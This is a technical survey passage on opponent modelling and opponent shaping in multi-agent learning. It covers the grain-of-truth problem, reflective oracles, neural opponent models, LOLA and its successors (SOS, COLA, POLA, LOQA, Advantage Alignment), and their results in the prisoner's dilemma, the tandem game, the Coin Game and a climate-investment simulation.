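Some small lists of candidate policies contain a best response to any prior over the list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) discusses one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy on it cooperates until a fixed round or until the co-player defects, whichever comes first, then defects forever. The list also includes the policy that never defects first. Once somebody has defected, every candidate defects forever, so the best response is to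 defect too. While both are cooperating, a player only has to decide when to stop. With a discount factor of 0.96, continuing to cooperate is better as long as the chance that the other player stops in any given round stays below about 28%. Because each player's best response is on the list, two players who use it can each give positive weight to the other's actual policy. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some round onwards.

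This no longer holds if tit-for-tat is added to the list. A player that has defected and met defection in return can't tell whether the other will ever cooperate again. If tit-for-tat is likely enough, the player does better to cooperate once, which loses 1 immediately but gains 1 in every later round if the other is playing tit-for-tat. No policy on the list would do this, because tit-for-tat would copy the other's defection and the rest would never cooperate again after it. A co-player using the same list can therefore no longer predict the player's best response.

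In 1997, the economist John Nachbar proved that in a wide range of repeated games, players cannot both learn to predict each other and play optimally given their beliefs, under conditions that require the strategies under consideration to be reasonably varied. Matching pennies gives some intuition. The matcher wins if it correctly predicts the other player's next move and loses if the other player correctly predicts its own, so two players that never randomise cannot both be right. They could both be right about the odds if each tossed a fair coin, but a Bayesian player has no positive reason to do that, because it is willing to toss a coin only when it expects the same payoff from heads and tails, and then showing heads every time would look just as good.

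Including every policy in the prior doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many policies and no prior can give each of them a positive probability. The policies that a computer program can carry out are countable, so a prior can cover all of them. However, a player that updates over all programs and then best-responds usually needs a policy that no program can carry out, so the prior doesn't cover the player's own policy. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

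The theorem shows that sophisticated learners who all predict and optimise will normally have misspecified models of each other, even if their designers made no mistake. It doesn't prevent an agent from accurately modelling a co-player that follows a simple fixed rule. Players who fail to predict each other also don't necessarily do badly, as the players in Shapley's cycle earned more than they would have in equilibrium.

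### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues answered the impossibility results with a class of policies that avoids the regress. They imagine programs that can consult an oracle, a device that answers questions about what other programs will do. Each question consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

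The oracle is possible because it can answer randomly. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output whichever one the oracle says is less likely. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 and 0 equally often, so both answers are allowed. An oracle that stays consistent even when programs query it about themselves is called reflective.

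A player with access to such an oracle can choose a best response without simulating its co-player. It builds a program that outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when the first action is worth more than the second, then asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half. When the actions are worth the same, the oracle's answer may be random, which makes the player's choice random too. In matching pennies, two players who know each other's programs and both choose this way must each show heads with probability one half. If the oracle's answer made the matcher show heads for certain, the other player would show tails, and the matcher would do better by switching to tails.

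The class of policies that programs with this oracle can carry out contains every computable policy and a best response to a broad range of priors over the class itself, so each Bayesian player's prior can include the other's policy. Leike and colleagues (2016) concluded from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that such players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including two of the 2016 paper's three authors, wrote that the earlier paper had not fully correctly formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and they presented their own proof.

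The players also need to know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues construct two Bayesian players who play matching pennies without knowing the game. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds and the other player one-third, though either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Neither does, because each player's prior gives a high probability to never earning anything again if it departs from its routine. Each prior also gives some probability to the true environment (a "grain of truth"), but the players never try the actions that would reveal it.

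Thompson sampling solves this problem. A player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. This makes the player try actions that look bad on average but might be good. If every player does this, the probability that a given player is playing close to a best response approaches 1, even when the players don't know the game. They still may not learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

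This solution is far from practical because no program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but nobody can tell when they have. All players must also rely on the same oracle, and this determines in advance which of the many consistent sets of mutual beliefs they hold. The solution shows that Nachbar's difficulty isn't purely logical, but it isn't available to players with separately designed models and limited computing power.

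### Neural opponent models

A neural network can learn to predict a co-player's actions without a list of candidates. In the simplest version, it takes the recent history as input and outputs a probability for each of the co-player's possible next actions. Training lowers the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the action the co-player took. Apart from a constant, this average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the co-player's behaviour and the network's predictions. Training therefore moves the network towards the closest policy it can represent, just as Bayesian updating shifts beliefs towards the closest candidate.

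A large network can represent far more policies than anyone could list, but its inputs and training data still limit it. Albrecht and Stone note that many methods assume they know which parts of the history a co-player responds to, and that predictions can be very unreliable when that assumption is wrong. A network given only the last three moves as input cannot learn to predict a player that never forgives a defection. Nothing in training ensures that the network will predict sensibly for kinds of co-player missing from its training data.

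He He, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues did early work on opponent modelling with deep reinforcement learning in 2016. They fed information about the opponent's behaviour into the network that estimates the value of the agent's actions. Training the network to predict the opponent explicitly was optional. One version learned to weight several sub-networks according to the opponent, so it could discover different kinds of opponent without labels. They tested the approach on a simplified soccer game and a quiz game.

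An agent often can't see what its co-player sees or does. Georgios Papoudakis, Filippos Christianos and Stefano Albrecht dealt with this in 2021 by using more information in training than during play. One network, the encoder, compresses the agent's own observations and actions into a short list of numbers, known as an embedding. During training, a second network has to reconstruct the co-player's observations and actions from that embedding, which forces the encoder to pick up whatever clues the agent's own view contains. Afterwards the second network is no longer needed, and the agent chooses its actions using its own observations and the embedding. (A network with memory can also adapt to a co-player within an episode without any separate opponent model.)

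These methods learn from co-players' past behaviour, so their models may soon be out of date if a co-player is also reasoning about the agent. In model-based opponent modelling, which Xiaopeng Yu, Jiechuan Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, the agent tries to anticipate such changes using an environment model, a simulator that predicts the consequences of actions. The agent first learns to imitate the opponent's observed policy, then uses the simulator to work out how the opponent could improve against the agent's current policy. This gives a second imagined opponent, and repeating the step gives more sophisticated ones. During play, the agent weights these imagined policies by how well they explain the opponent's recent actions.

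This is also a form of Bayesian updating over a list of candidate policies, but the simulator generates the candidates. The agent may then recognise an opponent that reasons one or two steps further than before. The list may still omit opponents that change in other ways, and errors in the simulator affect every policy it generates.

### Predicting where an opponent is heading

The food-gathering experiments by Petran and Edelkamp include a test of whether an agent uses its prediction of the opponent's goal. Two agents move around an 11-by-11 grid. An agent gets one point for each piece of food it reaches first, and each gets half a point if they arrive together. One map has five pieces close together in the middle, and the other has seven pieces spread out behind walls. The agents can see two squares in each direction in thick fog and five in thin fog, and they can't see through walls.

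The opponent model is a transformer, the type of network that language models use. It reads up to 50 of the learner's past observations and the changes between them, since a change may show that the opponent has just disappeared into the fog. It outputs a heatmap showing the probability that each square is the opponent's destination. The learner's network receives this heatmap as an extra layer on top of the map of walls and food.

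The system isn't told where the opponent was heading, so after each game the training program works backwards and labels every moment with the next piece of food the opponent reached, or with its final position if it reached none. It blurs this label slightly so that a near miss counts as a smaller error than a distant one. The labelling uses the true state of the game, including what the fog hid, but the learner doesn't need this information during play.

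Petran and Edelkamp also had to train the heatmap network before the learner. When both started from scratch, the early heatmaps were no better than noise, so the learner's network learned to ignore them and rarely started using them later. This suggests that an opponent model can be useless to an agent if it becomes accurate too late.

The baseline was an otherwise identical learner without the heatmap. Both learners trained against an opponent that heads for the nearest food unless it believes the learner is closer. Results depended heavily on the training method, and training usually worked when learning updates looked three steps ahead. With these updates, on the map with scattered food, the learner with the heatmap collected 95% of an even share in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog, while the baseline collected between 77% and 88%. On the map with dense food, both collected close to an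 even share, and slightly more than that in thin fog, because they had learned to exploit the opponent's simple rule.

When updates used only one step of lookahead, the baseline often failed to learn properly. On the scattered map in thin fog, all three of its training runs ended with 37% to 46% of an even share. In thick fog, one run collapsed entirely. The learner with the heatmap never collapsed on either map, so the opponent model seemed to make training more stable.

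To test whether the trained agents relied on the heatmap, Petran and Edelkamp replaced it with zeros during play. For the scattered map, the table shows how many more pieces of food per game the learner collected than the baseline, first with the heatmap and then without it.

| Opponent | Fog | Three-step training | Blindfolded | One-step training | Blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training opponent | thick | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
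| Training opponent | thin | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| New forager | thick | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| New forager | thin | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | thick | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | thin | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

(The one-step results in thick fog leave out the baseline run that collapsed.)

Where training had worked well, removing the heatmap eliminated the learner's whole advantage over the baseline in five of the six cases. Against the training opponent, the learner's score fell from 3.33 pieces to 2.23 in thick fog, well below the baseline's, but only from 3.50 to 3.02 in thin fog. This makes sense if the agent depends more on the heatmap when it can see less. After one-step training, however, the learner kept at least part of its advantage against every opponent without the heatmap. Most of the benefit there seems to have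 come from better training, not from predicting the opponent during play. The same was true on the dense map in thick fog, where the advantage over the baseline after one-step training was 0.57 with the heatmap and 0.53 without it.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the blindfold test. The agent had never seen an all-zero heatmap in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. That could explain why a blindfolded agent sometimes does worse than one that never had a heatmap.

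The new forager picks a random piece of food and sticks with it until it believes the food is gone. After three-step training, the advantage against this forager is 0.31 to 0.52, which shows that the learner's policy works against an opponent it had not trained with. This is weak evidence that the heatmap itself generalises, because the games used to prepare the heatmap network included this kind of forager. The thick-fog result is also uncertain because its standard deviation across training runs is as large as the advantage.

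The tracker, the opponent that follows the learner, can also see through the fog. After three-step training, the differences of 0.12 and 0.02 against it were well within the variation between runs. The tracker gave up about 2.2 pieces of its own food to take about one from the learner.

A simpler aid could replace the heatmap in some conditions. In a separate comparison, Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a map of the estimated positions of the food and the opponent. Averaged over both training methods on the scattered map, the heatmap learner's advantage over the baseline against the training opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, partly because the baseline improved and partly because the heatmap learner got worse. In thick fog, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60. Knowing roughly where the opponent was worked about as well as predicting its destination when the agents could see fairly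 far, but not when they could see very little.

Each condition had only three training runs, so small differences in these results mean little. The baseline also lacked the 50 past observations used to produce the heatmap, so some of the heatmap's benefit may come from memory rather than goal prediction. A baseline with the same memory but no goal prediction would help separate the two effects.

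## Anticipating a co-player's next learning step

The opponents in the food-gathering experiments never changed their rules. If a co-player is learning, an agent can also try to predict how the co-player's policy will change, and the agent's own behaviour affects that change. Foerster and colleagues used this idea in a learning rule called "learning with opponent-learning awareness" (LOLA). A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is about to take one ordinary learning step, and adjusts its own policy so that the step will work to its advantage.

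### Deriving the update

Let θ₁ stand for the numbers that define agent 1's policy, such as its five probabilities of cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and let θ₂ stand for agent 2's. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) are the two agents' expected returns. A naive learner improves its own return while treating the co-player as fixed:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

The gradient ∇₁V₁ lists how fast V₁ rises with each of the numbers in θ₁, and δ is the size of the learning step.

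A LOLA agent supposes that agent 2 is about to make a step of the same kind:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

Here η is the learning rate that agent 1 attributes to agent 2. Agent 1 then tries to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after that step. For a small step, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

The added term is positive when agent 2 is about to move in a direction that helps agent 1. Both of its factors depend on θ₁, so differentiating the whole expression gives

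∇₁V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂ + (∇₁Δθ₂) ∇₂V₁

∇₁V₁ is the naive gradient. The middle term corrects it for agent 2's predicted parameters after its step. The last term accounts for agent 1's influence on that step, combining how agent 1's parameters would change the step with how much agent 1 would gain from the change. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, labels the two corrections "anticipate" and "shape".

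Foerster and colleagues dropped the prediction term because they wanted to focus on shaping. Substituting the naive step for Δθ₂ gives their rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [ ∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁ ]

Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser published an earlier method in 2010, which later authors call LookAhead. It predicts the co-player's next learning step but ignores the agent's own influence on that step.

### Why influence can produce reciprocity

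In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent learns to defect just as a naive learner does. If agents 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities p and q, agent 1's expected payoff is 2q − p − 2. Nothing agent 1 does changes how much agent 2 loses by cooperating, so both corrections are zero.

Memory changes this. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability a after agent 2 has cooperated and with probability b after agent 2 has defected, while agent 2 simply cooperates at some rate q. Cooperating costs agent 2 one point immediately and brings it 2(a − b) points on average in the next round. Its average payoff per round therefore changes with q at the rate

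2γ(a − b) − 1

Agent 1 can now affect the direction in which agent 2 learns. Let a, b and q all start at one half, with γ = 0.96. The naive gradient is −0.48 for both a and b, because agent 1 would save points by cooperating less in either situation. The influence term adds 3.84η to the gradient for a and subtracts 3.84η from the gradient for b. If η is above 0.125, agent 1 becomes more willing to cooperate after cooperation and less willing after defection, moving towards tit-for-tat. Once a − b exceeds about 0.52, a naive co-player starts to cooperate more.

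Prediction alone cannot achieve this. Agent 1 can predict that agent 2 will soon cooperate less, but each act of cooperation still lowers agent 1's payoff by a point, so the slopes for a and b never become positive.

In matching pennies, the two corrections are equal because one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the matcher and the column player both show heads 60% of the time. The matcher's naive gradient is 0.4, which pushes it towards more heads. With η = 0.1, the influence term reduces the gradient to 0.24, because showing heads more often gives the column player a stronger reason to switch to tails. The influence term pulls both players towards showing heads half the time, so their policies spiral inwards, whereas the policies of naive learners circle.

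### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues ran each pairing 50 times. In one version the agents used exact gradients, and in the other they estimated the gradients from sampled games.

| | Naive pairs | LOLA pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, exact: average payoff per round** | −1.98 | −1.06 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20.8% | 81.0% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, sampled: average payoff per round** | −1.98 | −1.17 |
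| **Tit-for-tat** | 20.0% | 66.4% |
| **Matching pennies, exact: equilibrium play** | 0% | 98.8% |
| **Matching pennies, sampled: equilibrium play** | 13.2% | 93.2% |

The payoffs show almost complete defection between naive learners and almost complete cooperation between LOLA agents, and they are easier to interpret than the 20.8% for naive learners. That figure cannot mean that a fifth of the pairs cooperated through tit-for-tat, since this alone would have raised their average payoff to about −1.8. Part of it may come from constant defection, which matches tit-for-tat whenever the co-player has just defected.

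LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against older learning algorithms, including WoLF and two forms of Q-learning. In the matching pennies tournament it finished near the middle, as expected of a player that learns to choose heads and tails with equal probability.

A separate test with exact gradients paired different kinds of learner in the prisoner's dilemma. It included a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its co-player is using ordinary, first-order LOLA. Each cell gives the row learner's payoff per round and then the column learner's:

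| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its co-player uses. It scores −1.28 rather than −1.99 against a naive learner, and −1.04 rather than −1.54 against a LOLA learner. When one of two naive learners switches to LOLA, the other also scores higher, but gains less.

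When a second-order LOLA agent meets a first-order one, its assumption about the co-player's learning rule is correct, yet it earns only −1.17, compared with −1.04 for a first-order agent in the same position. The co-player's payoff also falls, to −1.14, so the more accurate assumption leaves both agents worse off. Foerster and colleagues took this as encouraging evidence against an arms race of ever higher orders, but they tested only one game with one step size. They also left open whether an adversary that searches more widely than gradient methods do could exploit LOLA.

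### Estimating the co-player's parameters

The basic rule needs θ₂ itself, which an agent would rarely know outside a simulation. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried using an estimate instead in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets one point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. If both agents take every coin they can reach, they average zero points.

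Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents knew each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. When they had to estimate the parameters from each other's recent actions, the share fell to about 60%, only 10 percentage points above what they would get by ignoring colour. An agent gains one point for each coin it takes, but its co-player loses two if the coin is the co-player's colour, so the pair's combined gain per coin fell from about 0.6 to 0.2.

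LOLA's update depends on the co-player's weights, and estimating them adds both noise and systematic error to the gradient. Better predictions of the co-player's actions would not entirely solve this. Very different sets of weights in a neural network can produce the same behaviour, so even a perfect record of what a co-player does isn't enough to identify its weights.

### When both agents expect the other to yield

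LOLA assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents learn together, each has a false model of the other. They still learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but Letcher, Foerster and colleagues constructed a game in which both do badly (*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, 2018).

Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions. They choose how hard to pedal, x and y, where negative numbers mean pedalling backwards. Their losses, which they want to make as small as possible, are

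L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x  and  L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Both riders lose if x and y do not cancel out, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. The slope of each rider's loss with respect to its own pedalling is 2(x + y) − 2. Naive learners stop changing when this slope is zero, at x + y = 1. If they pedal equally hard, x = y = 0.5 and each has a loss of 1 − 1 = 0.

Now let both use the original LOLA rule with an assumed learning rate of 0.1. Rider 1 expects its co-player to change y by

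Δy = −0.1 × (2(x + y) − 2)

An increase of 1 in x makes this expected step 0.2 lower. A lower y is good for rider 1, whose loss rises with y at a rate of 2(x + y), so the influence term contributes −0.4(x + y) to the slope of its loss. Rider 1 stops changing when

2(x + y) − 2 − 0.4(x + y) = 0

The solution is x + y = 1.25. Rider 2 reasons the same way and stops at the same point. With x = y = 0.625, each rider has a loss of 1.5625 − 1.25 = 0.3125.

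At this point each rider's model predicts that the other will reduce its pedalling by 0.05 in the next step, but neither rider changes its pedalling. The prediction is wrong in the same way at every step, and the update rule never compares it with what happened. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

Other versions of LOLA do even worse here. Letcher and colleagues keep the prediction term, which moves the resting point to x + y = 4/3 and the loss to 4/9 each. They observed this average loss in 300 simulated runs. Hutter's version avoids the first-order approximation, and its formula gives x + y = 1.3125, with a loss of about 0.41 each.

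The original rule works as intended against the co-player it assumes. If one rider uses LOLA, the other is naive, and both actually learn at rate 0.1, the sum of their values settles at about 1.11, but the LOLA rider keeps pedalling harder while the naive rider eases off. In the long run, the LOLA rider's loss falls by about 0.044 per step and the naive rider's loss rises by the same amount, without limit.

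### Assuming the wrong learning rate

A LOLA agent also has to choose η, which may differ from the rate at which its co-player really learns. In the tandem game, two riders who use the original rule and attribute the same rate η to each other settle at

x + y = 1 / (1 − 2η)

| Assumed learning rate | Final x + y | Loss per rider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
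| 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 20 |

The actual learning rate affects only how quickly they get there, as long as it is small enough for learning to converge. As the assumed rate approaches one half, the losses grow without limit.

The same overestimate helps a LOLA rider against a naive rider. If the naive rider learns at 0.1 and the LOLA rider assumes 0.3, the LOLA rider's long-run gain per step is nearly four times as large as with the correct rate. A higher η makes the LOLA rider push the co-player harder, whether or not it matches the co-player's real rate. Hutter therefore treats η as part of the strategy of whoever deploys an agent. Setting η near zero gives a naive learner, and setting it far above the co-player's real rate amounts to looking several of the co-player's steps ahead.

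Assuming too low a rate can also lead to poor outcomes. In the simple version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the benefit of influencing the co-player outweighed the immediate loss from cooperating only when η was above 0.125. That threshold depends on the scale of the payoffs and how the agents represent their policies. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, found the same pattern in experiments, where every method they tested, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection when the assumed rate was low.

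### Limiting the attempt to influence

LookAhead riders, like naive ones, stay at rest when x + y = 1, because a naive co-player would not move from there and the prediction term is therefore zero. But LookAhead agents only predict the co-player's learning and don't try to change it, so they mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Letcher and colleagues combined LOLA and LookAhead in stable opponent shaping (SOS). SOS multiplies LOLA's influence term by a number between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. It chooses this number so that the influence term never turns the update against LookAhead's direction, and so that the term fades as the naive gradients approach zero. Shaping therefore stops near points where naive learners would stop. With small enough learning rates, SOS provably converges to stable points of this kind if it starts close to them.

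In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and earned almost the same payoffs as LOLA agents. In the tandem game, the SOS agents' losses averaged zero.

SOS still assumes that the co-player is a naive learner with a known learning rate, but it limits how far the agent acts on this assumption. The original version also gives both agents the same multiplier at each step, which Hutter points out requires some coordination. Hutter had each agent calculate its own multiplier and then paired SOS with LOLA in the tandem game. Two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent. LOLA was the better choice whichever algorithm the other agent used, so two designers choosing algorithms for their agents would face a prisoner's dilemma.

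Hutter found a more dangerous conflict in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. An agent that anticipates its co-player's learning can push the co-player into swerving. When both agents try this, they may both go straight, because each is pushing towards a different equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' attempts to influence each other can instead lead to cooperation, which suits both.

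### Making expectations consistent

One might expect the tandem problem to disappear if each agent had a correct model of the other's learning rule. Second-order LOLA assumes a first-order co-player, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order one, and so on. If the updates converge as the order rises, two agents that both use the limiting update model each other's rule correctly.

LOLA's updates don't always converge as its order increases. Willi and colleagues show that in the tandem game, with a learning rate of 1 and a starting point of x = y = 0, a naive learner would add 2 to its parameter, first-order LOLA would add 6, second-order 14 and third-order 30.

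Their alternative, COLA (for "consistent LOLA"), looks for the limit directly. Let f₁ and f₂ be the rules by which the two agents change their parameters. The rules are consistent if each is the best gradient step given the other:

f₁ = −α ∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −α ∇₂ L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

Here α is both the assumed and the actual learning rate. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ as neural networks and trains them on many randomly chosen pairs of policies to make the two sides of each equation match. In the tandem game, COLA satisfied the equations almost exactly even at a learning rate of 1, whereas raising the order of LOLA at that rate increased the mismatch.

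But consistency does not prevent the riders from overshooting. With a rate of 0.1, one can solve the equations by hand for rules that depend only on x + y. In the solution that the higher orders of LOLA approach, each rider changes its pedalling by about

0.171 − 0.146(x + y)

The riders come to rest at x + y ≈ 1.17, where each has a loss of 0.2. This is lower than with ordinary LOLA but higher than with two naive learners. Each rider now correctly expects the other to stay still, but it still has a reason to push because it accounts for how the other's rule responds to its own pedalling.

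Willi and colleagues proved more generally that no consistent pair of linear rules for the tandem game preserves more than one of the naive learners' resting points, and that at a rate of 1 there is a consistent pair that preserves none. This contradicted an earlier suggestion that inconsistency caused LOLA's failure there. A false model of the co-player makes the loss larger, but much of it comes from both agents trying to influence each other. COLA is also still inaccurate about timing. Each agent calculates as if the other could respond immediately to the change it is now choosing, but Letcher and colleagues had pointed out that a co-player cannot see this change until the next step.

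Consistency helped more in some other games. In an ultimatum game, one player can offer to split $10 evenly or to keep $8, and the other can reject the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. At a high learning rate, only COLA reliably reached the even split, but at low rates every method reached the unequal one. In the prisoner's dilemma at a high rate, COLA agents learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and came close to the best possible combined payoff. But COLA needs full access to the co-player's payoffs and parameters, and it is consistent only if the co-player uses the matching rule.

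### Comparing behaviour instead of parameters

In the Coin Game, LOLA had trouble when an agent knew only its co-player's actions. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, traced part of this to how LOLA measures change. When they gave two networks different weights that produced the same policy, one LOLA update led to very different policies. Rewriting the five cooperation probabilities in terms of other parameters was enough to stop LOLA from finding tit-for-tat.

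Their method, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures how much the behaviour changes. Agent 1 chooses its new policy π₁′ to minimise

L₁(π₁′, π₂′) + β D(π₁, π₁′)

Here D measures how differently the old and new policies act, β sets the penalty for a large change, and π₂′ is agent 2's response to π₁′ under a similar penalty. The expression depends only on behaviour, so two networks that represent the same policy will still share a policy after the update, provided that the minimum is unique. An agent can therefore use any convenient network to represent its opponent's policy.

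POLA's exact minimisation is usually too hard, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with repeated gradient steps. When agents remembered only one round of the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA with neural networks often failed to learn tit-for-tat if the reward for cooperating was low, while the POLA approximation succeeded. When the networks had memory of the whole game, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other, while LOLA agents often learned to defect against each other. POLA agents also usually defected against an opponent that always defected.

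Estimating the co-player's policy made little difference to POLA's results in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game it reduced cooperation slightly, much less than the drop Foerster and colleagues found with LOLA, though the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable. POLA needs many simulated games per update, and the agents in these tests knew the game's rules well enough to run them. It also keeps LOLA's central mistake, which is that each agent models the other as simply improving its own payoff when the other is in fact trying to influence it.

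### Modelling what the co-player values

An agent can try to influence its co-player without simulating a learning step. *LOQA* (2024), by Milad Aghajohari and colleagues, relies on an assumption about how the co-player chooses actions. If Q₂(s, b) is the return that the co-player can expect from action b in state s, the assumed policy is

π₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

The sum is over all actions b′ available to the co-player. Actions with higher expected returns are more likely, but none has probability zero. The agent estimates these returns from games it has played. Since these returns depend on the agent's own policy, it can calculate how changing that policy would change the co-player's choices.

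Against a player that ignores its actions, a co-player in the prisoner's dilemma loses 1 by cooperating once, so under this formula it cooperates about 27% of the time. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating once also gains it 1.92 in the next round, a net gain of 0.92 if nothing else changes, so it cooperates over 70% of the time.

The formula may overestimate the effect of a small change. Suppose the agent becomes slightly more reciprocal and halves what the co-player loses by cooperating, from 1 to 0.5. The formula predicts that cooperation will rise from 27% to 38%. But a co-player ten times as sensitive to differences in value would still cooperate less than 1% of the time, and one with a fixed policy wouldn't respond at all.

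Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) simplified this approach in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. They assume that co-players learn to maximise their own return and choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how sensitive co-players are to differences in the value Q.

Their method uses advantages, which measure how much better a particular set of actions turned out than the agent expected on average in that situation. Let A₁,ₜ and A₂,ₜ be the two agents' advantages at step t. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely if A₁,ₜ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁,ₜ with

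A*ₜ = A₁,ₜ + βγ ( Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁,ₖ ) A₂,ₜ

The sum covers all earlier steps k < t. If the agent has done well so far, the sum is positive and the agent favours actions that also benefit the co-player. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and the agent favours actions that harm the co-player.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1 and both players have been choosing at random in the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent cooperates now, its advantage is −0.5 and the co-player's is +1, averaged over what the co-player does in the same round. If the co-player cooperated in the only earlier round, the agent's past advantage, averaged over its own action, is +1. The adjusted advantage is then −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.31, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If the co-player defected, the past advantage is −1 and the adjusted advantage is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, so the agent becomes less likely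 to cooperate. The rule therefore tends towards tit-for-tat without calculating second derivatives.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's influence term has the same form as the term they add, apart from a factor that depends on how likely the co-player's action was. They also showed that, with a suitable choice of parameters, LOLA's influence term can be written using products of advantages. Their term is zero when the players are already in a Nash equilibrium, so it does not push them away from it.

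In experiments, Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, they did about as well as LOQA agents, cooperating with each other while avoiding exploitation by an agent that always defects. They were also tested in a much harder game, in which seven agents harvest apples that stop growing back if too many are taken. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploitative agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63, while the best alternative scored 0.94. Those figures come from the best of ten training runs for each method, so they don't show how reliably the training works.

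### Learning to share the cost of climate investment

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, which simulates companies and investors over a hundred years of climate change. Five companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. This spending lowers a company's own profits but reduces the risk of damage to all the companies.

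With more than one co-player, the agent adds a separate influence term for each. It multiplies its own past advantages by each co-player's current advantage and sums the products.

In the simulation's default settings, self-interest and collective welfare hardly conflicted. Making spending on climate risk 70 times as effective created a conflict between them. Advantage Alignment agents then accumulated more total wealth than agents that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when the PPO investors had an added incentive to favour green companies. The Advantage Alignment agents also reached the lowest possible climate risk while spending less to reduce it. PPO agents that all tried to maximise the group's total reward could not find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors.

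These agents trained together in one central process. All the companies shared one set of network parameters, and all the investors shared another, so every co-player learned by the same method. We can therefore infer little from the results about what would happen if the other companies learned differently, as real ones presumably would. PPO did better without parameter sharing, so the comparison uses each method's better version.

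Duque and colleagues also give a reason for the cooperation that is unrelated to accurate opponent modelling. Early in training, the agents' estimates of their own returns lag behind their improving policies, so outcomes tend to be better than expected and their past advantages tend to be positive. The formula then favours actions that help everyone. This bias would not exist with perfect estimates, and it fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may have kept the agents from settling into mutual defection.

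## Steering co-players that adapt

LOLA and the methods that grew out of it try to influence a co-player's next learning step, but a player can also influence a co-player over a much longer period. A co-player that keeps improving its own payoff tends to end up with the behaviour that has the highest payoff, so a player who controls how that payoff depends on the co-player's behaviour can often choose which behaviour it learns. The player doesn't need gradients to do this, and sometimes doesn't need to attend to the co-player at all. The co-player is vulnerable because it adapts, whereas an attacker who faces a fixed policy trained by self-play has to find mistakes the policy already makes.

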